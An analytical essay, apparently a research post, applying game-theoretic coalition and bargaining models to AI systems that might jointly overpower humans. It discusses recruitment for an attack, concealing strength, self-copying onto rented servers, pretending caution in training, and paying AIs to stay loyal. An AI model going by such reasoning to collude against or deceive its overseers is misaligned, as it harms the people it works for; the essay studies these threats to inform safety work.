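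Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a better answer in a later proof, which Damiani describes in *The Development of Positive Political Theory* (2026). They require every subgroup of a coalition to get at least what it could win by itself. In the example, the player that pays could join two of the partners it is paying and expel the third. These three would have 30 to divide, so they could all do better. A group of four has only 20 to divide, so it can't give every group of three within it the 30 those three could win alone.

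Butterworth was still partly right, because a player facing a terrible loss will offer a lot to avoid it. Shepsle (1974) supported the size principle with reservations. He thought some forces push coalitions toward the minimum size without keeping them there. An AI that expects its partners to destroy it might likewise offer them nearly everything it has. But if it hands over its weapons or computing power, it will be even less able to stop them from expelling it later.

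### Why are real coalitions often larger?

Riker himself expected larger coalitions when information is poor. He imagined 101 players, made up of two loyal blocs of 48 and five players who could join either side. A bloc needs 51 to win, so it has to recruit three of the five. He thought a bloc that can't tell who will accept should make offers to four or all five.

Suppose each player that gets an offer has an independent 90 percent chance of joining. A bloc that approaches three players gets all of them about 73 percent of the time. If it approaches four, it gets at least three about 95 percent of the time, and if it approaches all five, about 99 percent. Extra members also protect against defection, since the coalition can lose one and still win.

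AIs planning to attack humans would have very good reasons to recruit extra members as insurance, because a failed attack could mean shutdown for all of them. They would probably end up with more members than they needed. After victory, the extra members would no longer be useful as insurance against humans, but they would still expect a share. A coalition that grew large because it was unsure of winning could therefore have more partners to expel afterwards.

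Researchers have mostly tested the size principle on governments, by looking at which parties share the ministries. In *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, Improta (2023) examined 698 cabinets in 20 countries from 1945 to 2021. Only 28.5 percent were minimum winning coalitions, while 31 percent were coalitions with more parties than they needed for a majority. Most of the rest were minority governments or single-party majority governments. An earlier study of 17 countries by Mitchell and Nyblade found that 30.5 percent of governments were minimum winning coalitions.

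If we leave out minority and single-party governments, about 48 percent of the coalitions in Improta's data had no unnecessary members. This is a poor result for a principle that allows only such coalitions. Riker could blame the rest on bad information, but as Damiani points out in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (2026), that defence makes the principle very hard to test, since bad information could explain a coalition of any size.

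Parties also care about policy, so a party may want a partner whose votes it doesn't need if the two agree on what to do. Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, modelled parties with policy goals. The model predicts that as the largest party becomes bigger and closer to the political centre, the government changes from an oversized coalition to a minimum winning one, and then to a minority government. Crombez found support for this in eleven democracies.

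AIs that cared about what the others did with their resources might similarly keep a partner they could do without. But cabinets are a rather weak guide to what AIs would do after a war. A party that leaves a government keeps its seats in parliament and can win the next election, so its former partners still have to deal with it. An AI destroyed by its partners can't come back, and they gain much more by removing it than parties do by expelling a partner from government.

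### Three partners who can't trust any two

Riker's principle leaves out what happens after the first expulsion. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built their model around this question in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

In the model, each player has a fixed strength that everyone knows. In the basic case, a group with more than half of the total strength can expel everyone else without loss or risk of failure. Expelled players never return. No promise is binding, so the survivors can expel more players. When the expulsions stop, the remaining players divide everything in proportion to their strength. So each player wants first to survive, and then for the other survivors to have as little strength as possible.

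Suppose AIs A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker.

| Attackers | Victim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (7) | C (5) | B expels A |
| A and C (8) | B (4) | C expels A |
| B and C (9) | A (3) | C expels B |

In each pair, the weaker AI can see that it would be expelled next, so it refuses to attack. All three stay together, and A keeps a quarter of everything, B a third and C five twelfths. But Riker's principle suggests that A and B would expel C, since they are the weakest pair that can win. The core is empty here, as it was for three equal AIs, so the three hold together only because no two can trust each other.

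Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a coalition self-enforcing if no group within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and safe from a further expulsion. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal in strength. A group of three is self-enforcing if no two members are exactly equal and none is as strong as the other two together.

If a fourth AI, D, has a strength of 10, it is stronger than any two of the others combined. After helping two of them expel the third, it could expel those two as well, so they all refuse to work with it. A, B and C have a combined strength of 12 and know they will be safe with one another once D is gone, so they expel D, which loses everything despite being the strongest.

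The strongest AI isn't always the one expelled. If the four AIs have strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three stronger ones expel the weakest. They can trust each other because 4 and 7 together outweigh 10. In any group of three that included the weakest AI, one member could expel the other two.

All this depends on the lack of binding promises. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models how coalitions grow, but it assumes that members sign binding agreements and never renegotiate how they divide the gains. The paper suggests that allowing renegotiation would probably change the results considerably.

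### Why 1, 3, 7 and 15?

Suppose many AIs have nearly equal strengths, but small differences decide who wins when two groups have the same number of members. One AI alone is self-enforcing, but a coalition of two is not, because the slightly stronger member expels the other. A coalition of three is self-enforcing because if two members expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so it won't agree to the first expulsion.

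If there are four, five or six AIs, some group of three has more than half of the total strength and would be safe from further expulsions after expelling the rest, so the larger group breaks up. Seven AIs stay together, because no three of them are strong enough to beat the other four. A group of four, five or six could expel the rest, but it would then shrink to three, so the members who would lose their places refuse to take part.

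If a group of $k$ nearly equal AIs is self-enforcing, the next self-enforcing size is $2k + 1$. Any size from $k + 1$ to $2k$ fails, because some $k$ members can expel the rest and then stop. Starting from 1, this gives 3, 7, 15 and so on, or $2^m - 1$ for any positive whole number $m$. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin give these sizes for majority rule with relatively equal strengths.

| AIs at the start | AIs that remain |
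|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 |
| 3–6 | 3 |
| 7–14 | 7 |
| 15–30 | 15 |

Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would therefore shrink to fifteen if they were nearly equal and behaved as the model predicts. The five expelled would be the strongest, since the survivors prefer weaker partners. Under the same model, a thousand nearly equal AIs would shrink to 511. Riker's principle predicts that only eleven of the twenty would remain.

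Losing a single member to an accident could set off a purge, even in a coalition that had looked very stable for years. If one of fifteen AIs broke down, the remaining fourteen would no longer be self-enforcing, and seven of them would expel the other seven. If C broke down in the earlier example, B would immediately expel A.

### Foresight can help the attack on humans

In this model, being able to foresee whether partners would betray them can make AIs more likely to attack humans together. Suppose A, B and C have an even chance of defeating humans, and staying out is worth 0.1 to A. A expects to keep a quarter of everything after a victory, because it can see why no two of the three would turn on the other. Joining is worth $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, so A joins. If A expected its partners to expel it, joining would be worth nothing and A would stay out.

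Foresight reassures the three weaker AIs, but D, the strongest, can see that they would expel it after victory. D would therefore do better to stay out of the coalition, or to help humans if they offered it anything at all.

AIs with no foresight would not be much safer for humans. B and C would expel A, and C would then expel B, but only after the coalition had defeated humans. Humans benefit most when AIs can foresee a betrayal that will actually happen, but if A, B and C had foresight, they would not betray each other.

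### What if the AIs misjudge each other's strength?

B refuses to help C expel A because it is certain to lose to C afterwards. In practice, B might be less sure, because it could have strengths that C doesn't know about, or because the weaker side might sometimes win.

Suppose B thinks it has a chance $r$ of beating C in the final fight. B and C are certain to beat A, and the winner of the final fight takes everything, so attacking A gives B an expected share of $r$. Keeping the peace gives it one third. If B values resources in proportion to their amount, it attacks when $r$ is above one third, which can be true even if B thinks C is stronger.

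The first fight may also be risky, and both fights may be destructive. If B and C have a 90 percent chance of beating A, $r$ has to be above about 37 percent. If each fight also destroys a tenth of what is left, $r$ has to be above about 46 percent. These changes are fairly modest, but they could keep the three together even when B has a good chance against C.

Nearly equal AIs have a bigger problem. If three AIs can't tell which of them is strongest, any two of them would have about even chances in a fight against each other. Two can therefore expel the third and each expect half of everything, whether they then fight or divide it. Half is better than a third, so the group of three breaks up. Similarly, eight of fifteen AIs could expel the other seven and each expect an eighth, even if they knew that one of the eight would be expelled next, because none would know which.

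So the sizes 3, 7 and 15 depend on very small differences in strength that everyone can see and that always decide the outcome. If the AIs were exactly equal and a tie meant neither side could win, the self-enforcing sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the same sizes Jordan found for equal divisions in his pillage game. Such a small change in the assumptions gives different numbers, so it seems unwise to rely on any particular one.

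AIs would also have good reason to make their strength hard to judge. In the example with twenty AIs, one of the five strongest could save itself by seeming weaker than it was. If many AIs did this, none could be confident about who would survive the next expulsion, and they would lose the knowledge that had held the coalition together.

### What if attacking is harder than defending?

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also allow for contests in which a group needs more than a bare majority to expel the rest. A defender might have this advantage if it could hide copies of itself or fortify its data centres. One might expect this advantage to make every coalition safer.

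However, suppose an attacking group needs more than 60 percent of the total strength. B and C have 75 percent of the strength in the group of three, so they can still expel A. C would then have only about 56 percent of the remaining strength, too little to expel B, so B no longer has a reason to refuse and the two of them expel A. The advantage for defenders puts A at risk because it protects B from C afterward. A becomes safe again only if the threshold rises to at least 75 percent, because B and C together have no more than that.

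The advantage also works only if it lasts. An AI that relied on its fortified data centres would have to worry about whether its partner was developing a way to breach their defences.

### What if the AIs can grow or copy themselves?

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin keep each player's strength fixed, which is more reasonable for politicians than for AIs. If all the AIs grew at the same rate, nothing would change, because only their relative strengths matter. But if C grew by 10 percent each round while A and B stayed the same, its strength would pass 7 in the fourth round, and it could then expel both of them. D, which would otherwise certainly be expelled, would need even less time. It would rule alone if its strength grew from 10 to just over 12 before the others acted.

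An AI that copies itself onto extra hardware has grown if the copy shares its goal, but a selfish copy, which wants power for itself, is a new player. If seven nearly equal AIs each give half of their hardware to a selfish copy, there are fourteen players, and seven of them will expel the rest. An AI that wants power for itself therefore has reason to hesitate before making selfish copies, because it could be among those expelled.

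An AI might want to give up some of its strength. If D cut its strength from 10 to 4.5, it could form a self-enforcing group with A and B, whose strengths are 3 and 4. A and B would prefer D to C as a partner because C, with a strength of 5, would be stronger. The three would expel C, and D would keep about 39 percent of everything instead of nothing. But A and B would have to believe that D had really destroyed its extra hardware and couldn't quickly copy itself onto more. An AI may need only a few hours to copy itself onto a rented server, much less time than a general needs to replace a disbanded army.

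Captured hardware could also break up a group of three that would otherwise hold together. Suppose B and C expel A and capture its 3 units of strength. If they divide these in proportion to their own strengths, C is still stronger and can expel B, so B refuses as before. But if B takes 2 units and C takes 1, each has a strength of 6. Neither can then expel the other, and each has half of everything, more than it had in the group of three.

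To do this, B and C would have to capture exactly the right amounts of A's hardware and then stay equal. B would be in danger if C seized 2 units first, and uneven growth could later upset the balance, as in Jordan's game. The balance would be more likely to last if the AIs could build weapons or data centres so that neither could take control without the other.

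## Do AIs with modest wants divide resources more easily?

An AI has a reason to expel a partner only if it has some use for the partner's share. In models of expulsion and pillage, it always does, because every player prefers more to less without limit. Some AIs might instead have satiable goals, which a limited amount of resources satisfies fully or almost fully. Keeping one particular server running is an example. A resource-hungry goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is one for which more resources are always better and the value of each further unit falls little or not at all.

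A utility curve gives the value an AI puts on each amount of resources. Let $x$ be the AI's share of everything, and let owning everything be worth 1. A linear AI values a share at its size, so $u(x) = x$. A capped AI that needs only 1 percent has $u(x) = \min(x/0.01,\ 1)$. A logarithmic AI is somewhere in between, because it gains equally from every tenfold increase. If it puts no value on a millionth of everything or less, its curve above that point is

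$$u(x) = 1 + \frac{\log_{10} x}{6}$$

| AI | Value of 1 percent | Value of a third | Value of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Capped at 1 percent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithmic AI never stops wanting more, but going from a third of everything to all of it adds only 0.08 to its utility.

### When there is enough for everyone

Suppose three equally strong AIs have defeated humans, and any two can overpower the third. If each needs only 20 percent of the resources, all three can have what they need, with 40 percent left over. No two of them gain by expelling the third, so this division is in the core, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by acting on its own. The core would be empty if all three AIs were linear, meaning that they valued each additional unit of resources equally. Any number of AIs can reach a division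 in the core if their wants add up to no more than the total.

A stable division can exist even if the AIs' wants add up to slightly more than the total. If each of three AIs needs 40 percent, two can get 40 and the third 20. The third would like to team up with one of the others, but it has nothing to offer an AI that already has all it wants. Once each AI needs more than half, no division can satisfy two of them, and the core is empty again.

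The number of AIs matters as much as how modest they are, since a hundred AIs that each need 1 percent of the resources would use up everything. Copies of the same AI count separately if they are selfish. Forethought points out that humans would have to pay each selfish copy, whereas paying one would be enough if the copies didn't mind which of them got the money. A coalition dividing its spoils would likewise have to give each selfish copy its own share, but could give a single share to copies that didn't mind which of them received it.

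In this model, having one linear AI doesn't destabilize the coalition. If the two other AIs need only 10 percent each, the linear AI can have the remaining 80. It would like more, but it can't win without a partner, and neither of the others would gain by helping it. With two linear AIs, the coalition can break up. Suppose they hold 45 percent each and a modest AI holds 10. The linear AIs can expel the modest AI and split what is left evenly, which gives each of them more unless the fight would destroy at least 10 percent of all resources.

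However, the linear AI with 80 percent could turn its share into weapons and overpower both of its modest partners at once. If they foresaw this, they would demand far more than 10 percent each to defend themselves. AIs with modest wants can therefore end up seeking resources much as a linear AI does if they have to share with one.

### Competing goals and opposed goals

Modest wants help only if the AIs' goals conflict over resources alone. Suppose one AI wants a particular car to be red and another wants it to be blue. Each needs only a can of paint, but no amount of resources can satisfy them both.

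Hungry goals can be partly opposed. Suppose each of three linear AIs dislikes what its partners do with their resources, so that every unit a partner holds costs it $h$ units of utility. An equal division is then worth

$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2h}{3}$$

to each of them. This is negative if $h$ is above one half. Such an AI would rather be shut down, with humans keeping everything, than share a victory.

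Two AIs with different goals would have little need to divide resources if the same objects satisfied both goals. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) imagines someone who values duck-like things but doesn't know whether that means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like ducks. An AI could build things that do both. Two AIs that each had one of these goals could fill the universe with those same objects.

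### Easier to keep, harder to recruit

Modest wants, however, make an AI less likely to join a rebellion. If humans offer it a sure 1 percent of everything for staying loyal, an AI with modest wants might prefer that to a rebellion with a 0.5 chance of giving it a third of everything and an equal chance of leaving it with nothing.

| AI | Value of rebelling | Value of the payment | Rebels if the chance of success is above |
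|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.17 | 0.01 | 3 percent |
| Logarithmic | 0.46 | 0.67 | 72 percent |
| Capped at 1 percent | 0.5 | 1 | never |

The AI with linear utility rebels, and the other two take the payment. So modest AIs would be harder to recruit into a coalition but easier to hold together once they joined. The effect on recruitment is more useful to humans because it comes before the attack.

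But this depends entirely on humans offering something. If the alternative is shutdown, modest wants make an AI more willing to rebel. The capped AI then values the rebellion at 0.5, three times as much as the linear AI does. It would also value an equal split among 50 as much as a split among three, since 2 percent is still more than it needs.

There is also an argument for preferring AIs that want a lot. The linear AI would rebel at a 4 percent chance of success, so it would probably try early and fail, which would give humans very clear evidence of the danger. Modest AIs might wait quietly until victory was almost certain. But a 4 percent chance of losing the world is a very high risk to take for that evidence.

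### Giving AIs something to lose

The idea of making AIs easy to satisfy goes back at least to Shulman's 2010 paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Shulman thought these drives were less threatening in an AI that might defeat humans but couldn't be confident of it, because a lower chance of success weakens the motive to fight. He suggested that if developers couldn't make AIs that were reliably safe, they could still make AIs whose demands for resources were easy to meet. They could also commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

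Bostrom's paper adds the possibility of mixing a cheap goal into a hungry one. In a simplified version of his formula, an AI's utility is

$$U = U_1(1 + 0.1\,U_2)$$

where $U_1$ is, say, the number of paperclips it makes, and $U_2$ measures how far a cheap second goal is satisfied, from 0 to 1. In his example, the second goal is for alien AIs far away to build some small object, which gives the AI a reason to do what they want in return. Starting from $U_2 = 0$, an AI with 100 billion galaxies would give up 0.1 percent of them, or 100 million, to raise $U_2$ by one percentage point. (Bostrom's text puts the figure at a billion, but his formula gives 100 million.)

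An AI can want unlimited paperclips and still trade away galaxies for something others can provide using very few resources. Similarly, if an AI in a coalition wanted something only its partners could make, it would be worse off destroying them, however many resources it wanted.

The cautious AIs that Forethought proposes would have the utility function $u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it loses interest in more. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $800 has a utility of 0.9997 out of a maximum of 1, so an AI certain to receive it would rebel only if its chance of success was above 99.97 percent.

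The value of $\alpha$ doesn't have to be exact. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the AI treats gambles of around $1,000 almost as a linear AI would, but about $3.94 million is still enough to keep it loyal if it thinks the payment has a 51 percent chance of arriving and a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. That comes to roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for very capable AIs. But if $\alpha$ is too large, the AI will take small certain gains over larger uncertain ones, and may steal $10 when it could have earned $394.

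AIs that work for small payments might also work for anyone else who pays them, including a coalition trying to recruit them. Forethought replies that a rival couldn't outbid humans by offering more. If the AI thinks humans are 51 percent likely to pay it $394 and a rival is at most 50 percent likely to pay it anything, it stays with humans even if the rival offers the whole universe.

This works only if humans are the more trusted side. Suppose the AI gives the rival a 52 percent chance of paying. An offer of $400 is then worth $0.52 \times (1 - e^{-4})$, or about 0.5105, while even an unlimited offer from humans is worth no more than 0.51, so the rival wins the AI whatever humans promise. A coalition would usually find it hard to be the more trusted side, because it has to win before it can pay. If it has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the AI trusts it 80 percent to pay after a win,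 the chance of payment is only 40 percent. But a coalition that already had some money could pay in advance, and AIs like these wouldn't need much.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) starts from wants that AIs may already have by accident. For example, training might produce an AI that wants its grader to give it a high score. Developers could give it that score on every task using almost no resources, as long as they didn't catch it undermining them. The essay compares this want to hunger, which does little harm in people who can get food honestly, though almost anyone would lie or steal to avoid starving. Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants also makes it harder for hostile humans or other AIs to recruit it.

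Some wants are less modest than they sound. An AI that wants a high score is easy to satisfy, unless it wants the score as a means to long-term power. An AI that wants to influence the models its developer actually uses may also be hard to satisfy. And an AI might hide its wants because it expects developers to disapprove of them or to trust it less.

Redwood Research also worries about an AI whose motives are 90 percent modest and 10 percent ambitious. Once developers have satisfied its modest wants, its ambition may be the only motive left to guide it. Similarly, subjects who hate their ruler have more time to organise a rebellion when they don't have to struggle for food. But Redwood thinks the AI would still fear being caught by developers much more than a purely ambitious one would, because it would lose what they give it.

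### Does one hungry preference spoil everything?

*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs with many different wants would almost certainly be insatiable. People want only a limited amount of oxygen, but many would keep improving the world for as long as they could, so their preferences as a whole have no limit. Similarly, an AI might meet most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for one remaining goal.

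Even an AI with a single simple goal might never have enough resources. If it wanted one car to be red, it could always use more to check that the car was red, or to defend it against anyone who might repaint it, including aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

As a point about what an AI would do with free resources, this is hard to dispute, because a limited want plus an unlimited one is unlimited. Whether the AI would fight for them is another matter. Suppose 90 percent of an AI's utility comes from cheap wants that humans already satisfy, and the other 10 percent rises in proportion to its share of everything. If it stays loyal, it gets 0.9. If it joins the rebellion with a 0.5 chance of success and a one-third share, and loses everything if the rebellion fails, it gets

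$$0.5 \times \left(0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.47$$

The AI stays loyal even though its preferences as a whole are insatiable. It would rebel only if the chance of success were above about 96 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, it would join only if the insatiable part of its preferences had more than three quarters of the weight.

After a victory, three such AIs with equal shares would each have a utility of about 0.933. Two of them could expel the third and have 0.95 each, so they would do it if they were sure to win. If they would lose everything in a defeat, they would need a better than 98 percent chance of winning to attack, while AIs with linear utility would need only a better than 67 percent chance.

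A group of superintelligent AIs might well be more than 96 percent sure of beating humans, but they would find it much harder to be 98 percent sure of beating another superintelligence. A small insatiable preference could therefore be enough to make AIs attack humans but too weak to make them attack each other. This makes insatiable preferences a better reason to expect a takeover than to expect the AIs to fight each other afterward.

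Wanting more certainty gives an AI little reason to risk what it has for more resources. Suppose an AI wants only a red car and is 99.9 percent sure it has one. Using the whole universe to check could raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the AI shouldn't take more than about a 0.1 percent risk of losing the car to get those resources.

Defence is a more serious motive, because the threat could be large. Suppose a capped AI has everything it wants but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a partner will one day destroy it. Peace gives it an 80 percent chance of survival, so it gains by striking first if the attack has a better than 80 percent chance of removing the danger, even though it has no use for the partner's resources. Humans could be a threat too, since they might build a rival superintelligence.

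Forethought considers a similar worry, that cautious AIs would take over to prevent catastrophes. It answers that an AI with the proposed curve cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. If the AI can spend its wages now on a little of what it values, a likely payment is better than a less likely victory. This argument is convincing for an AI that wants some paperclips made this year, but not for one that wants to keep a particular car safe forever, because wages spent this year don't protect the car later.

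Even AIs that were easy to satisfy could be very bad for humans. As *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, an AI that wants only a few solar systems would probably start with this one, and could make Earth uninhabitable while extracting what it needed to reach the others.

### Is space big enough for hungry AIs?

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) cites an estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ stars. With so many stars available, it may seem absurd for AIs to fight over them.

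A linear AI values a share in proportion to its size, however large the total is. A third of $10^{20}$ stars is worth a third as much to it as all of them, and 1 percent is a poor offer even though it is a billion billion stars. A logarithmic AI becomes more content with a given share as the total grows. If it assigns a value of 0 to having one star and 1 to having $10^{20}$, each tenfold increase adds 0.05. A third of the stars is then worth about 0.98, and 1 percent is worth 0.9.

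Unclaimed space could still delay conflict between linear AIs. While there are free stars within reach, an AI may get more by sending out probes than by attacking a partner. But it could also do both. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to humans destroying chimpanzee habitat despite having plenty of land elsewhere, because they can use both. The free stars would also run out eventually, or one AI might try to reach them first and keep the others away.

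Patience also matters, because most of the resources in space would take an extremely long time to collect. An AI that cared mainly about the next hundred years would get little from distant galaxies, so it would compete for the resources of the solar system, where there is much less to share.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that once a state is rich enough, whether it gives the poor anything at all matters much more than whether it gives them 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its income. In one of their examples, an economy 50 to 75 times the size of today's could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5 percent of its output. AIs that had conquered the galaxy could keep humans in comfort with a far smaller fraction of their output, but they would do so only if they cared about humans at least slightly. AIs that didn't care at all would have a reason to keep even that small share for other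 uses.

### What are current models like?

Little direct evidence exists about current models' attitudes toward risk or large amounts of resources, and most of it concerns whether training can change those attitudes. Forethought cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on only 32 examples of cautious choices between gambles. The model then chose cautiously and described itself as cautious. Forethought also cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which models that learned caution with small stakes usually stayed cautious when the stakes were astronomical.

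So caution seems fairly easy to teach, but these models were choosing between gambles described to them and had no real chance to seize anything. A model that already had goals that demanded a lot of resources might also pretend to be cautious during training. Forethought accepts that the training would then fail, but hopes that models can learn caution before they are capable of pretending in this way.

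Asking models what they want hasn't been very informative so far. In two informal trials for the Redwood Research essay, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus could choose between a donation to charity and a 90 percent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It mostly denied having such wants. That could be true, but a summary of its reasoning in one trial included a denial that it was secretly seeking reward, which suggests it saw such wants as something to disown.

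Modest wants also don't protect humans from an AI that misjudges its chances. Redwood Research suspects that today's models are often overconfident, since they attempt problems they can't reliably finish in one go. The logarithmic AI in the earlier example should refuse a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success, but it would join if it mistakenly put the chance at 80 percent.

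## Would fear of later betrayal stop the coalition from forming?

An AI that correctly judges its chances against humans can still be wrong about its share of the spoils, because a partner that promised it half may later be strong enough to take more. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

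The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is that a state may attack a rival that is growing stronger, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. To avoid an attack now, the rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength. But once it is stronger, it will have good reason to demand more, and nobody can make it keep its word. The declining state foresees this and fights while its chances are still good.

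The declining state may fear the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had a lot to lose. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

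### How large does the shift in power have to be?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when a shift in power makes a peaceful bargain impossible. In a two-period version, suppose AI 1 and AI 2 have just defeated humans and are equally strong, but AI 1 will be stronger in the second period. Let $V$ be the value of all they have to divide over both periods, and let $M_i(t)$ be what AI $i$ can expect to get, minus its losses from fighting, if it fights in period $t$.

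In the second period AI 1 won't settle for less than $M_1(2)$, so the most it can credibly leave for AI 2 is $V - M_1(2)$. AI 2 does better to fight immediately if $M_2(1)$ is larger than that, or equivalently if

$$M_1(2) - M_1(1) > V - [M_1(1) + M_2(1)]$$

Peace between the two AIs fails when AI 1 would gain more in bargaining strength by waiting than the two would save by not fighting.

Suppose two AIs are dividing spoils worth 1, and each would lose 0.05 in a fight. If AI 1 would win with a probability of 0.5 now and 0.8 later, it can expect 0.45 from fighting now and 0.75 from fighting later. This gain of 0.3 is larger than the 0.1 that the two AIs would lose in total by fighting. AI 2 can expect 0.45 if it fights now and at most 0.25 if it waits, so it fights now.

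This assumes that the AIs can use hardly any of the spoils in the first period, which might be true if most of the resources were in distant space. If they could use up half of the spoils immediately, AI 1 could offer AI 2 that half, and AI 2 would do better to accept than to fight.

Powell also gives a simpler rule for players who care about the future almost as much as the present. If fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of everything, war follows when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than $d/(1-d)$. When fighting destroys 10 percent, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. When it destroys 20 percent, the rise must exceed 25 points, and when it destroys half, no rise is large enough. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* extends this work to shifts that take many periods and concludes that fairly slow ones can also cause preventive war.

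### The weaker AI's decision

Before the attack on humans, AI 1 offers AI 2 half of the spoils, but victory will make AI 1 stronger, perhaps because it is better placed to take over the data centres. Once humans have lost, AI 1 would win a fight with probability 0.8. AI 2 could expect $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$ from fighting, so AI 1 needs to leave it only about 0.15 to keep it from fighting, whatever AI 1 promised earlier.

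If the coalition has a 0.5 chance of defeating humans, joining is worth $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ to AI 2. It would be worth 0.25 if AI 2 could rely on the promise. A safe outside option worth 0.1 is therefore enough to keep AI 2 out. AI 1 is also worse off if it can't win alone. It would settle for less than it will be able to take, but it can't prove this.

The result is fairly sensitive to how the two would bargain after victory. AI 2 should expect at least 0.15, and AI 1 would give up as much as 0.25 to avoid a fight. If they split equally what they saved by not fighting, AI 2 would get 0.2, and joining would be worth exactly as much as staying out. If AI 1's chance of winning a fight were instead 0.95, AI 2 might get nothing, because it would lose as much by resisting as it could expect to win.

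### What if the weaker AI can strike first?

AI 2 stays out in this example because AI 1 becomes stronger at the moment of victory. If that shift came a month later, AI 2 could attack while they were still equally strong. It could then expect 0.45 of the spoils, so joining would be worth 0.225, more than twice its outside option. AI 1 can do the same calculation. Both might join, each knowing that they would fight as soon as humans had lost.

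So the expectation of a war between the partners doesn't necessarily protect humans, and the chance to start that war can make joining worthwhile. Humans are safer if the weaker AI would have no time to act before its partner pulled ahead. They could also benefit if the balance of power shifted while the AIs were still fighting them. If AI 1 captured most of the chip supply halfway through, AI 2 might attack it or change sides before humans had lost everything.

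If attacking first gives an advantage, peace can be impossible even when neither AI is growing stronger. In Powell's version, attacking first raises an AI's chance of winning by $f$, and being attacked first lowers it by $f$. If the AIs are patient and fighting destroys 10 percent of everything they would divide, no division leaves both better off not attacking once $f$ is above about 5.6 percentage points.

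Fearon illustrates the advantage of attacking first with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the first betrayal is fatal. Fearon doubts that states are often in such an extreme position. Even the states of 1914, whose leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. AIs that could disable each other within seconds might be closer to the gunslingers.

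### Do people hold back when they expect to fight an ally?

*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) tested this in a laboratory. Two allies competed with a third player for a prize of 450. All three chose how much to spend, and each side's chance of winning was its share of the total spending. If the allies won, they could split the prize or fight each other for all of it, and one ally could usually start a fight alone.

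In theory, allies who expect to split the prize equally should beat the third player a third of the time. Allies who are certain to fight over it should win only a fifth of the time, because each would spend a quarter of the prize on the second contest and so values victory less.

The participants did respond to the danger of a later fight. When the peaceful split gave one ally less than the other, the allies were more likely to fight, and they put less effort into beating the third player. They also fought more if one of them had contributed much more than the other to the victory. In some games they had to declare in advance whether they intended to split peacefully. Most of those who declared publicly said they would, but these declarations didn't make a fight less likely.

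The evidence on effort is mixed. *Brothers in Arms* (2010), a working paper on a similar game, reported that allies who expected to fight each other later did not hold back, but Ke and colleagues cite a later paper that found they did hold back. The players in these games could also only spend less on the alliance, not leave it. AIs that held back in this way would still be attacking humans, though they would be easier to defeat than if they attacked with full effort.

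### What could shift power between AIs?

Victory is likely to change the balance of power between the partners, because some abilities matter much more against humans than against other AIs. An AI that is good at deceiving people might be essential to the attack but of little use afterwards. Victory also removes the partners' common enemy. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* examined real wars and found that shifts in power within a winning coalition made war between its members more likely, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. An AI that feared its partners might therefore prefer to leave humans strong enough to remain a threat.

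Chips and factories are like strategically important territory. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad. One major reason was that the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Two AIs might find it just as hard to agree on who gets the only factory that makes advanced chips. Almost any other division of resources would leave them roughly as strong as before, but the one with the factory could soon outgrow the other.

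Such a lead grows quickly because an AI could fill a captured data centre with copies of itself within hours. Developers can also upset the balance by upgrading one AI or replacing it with a newer model that never agreed to the deal.

### Would AIs be afraid to improve themselves?

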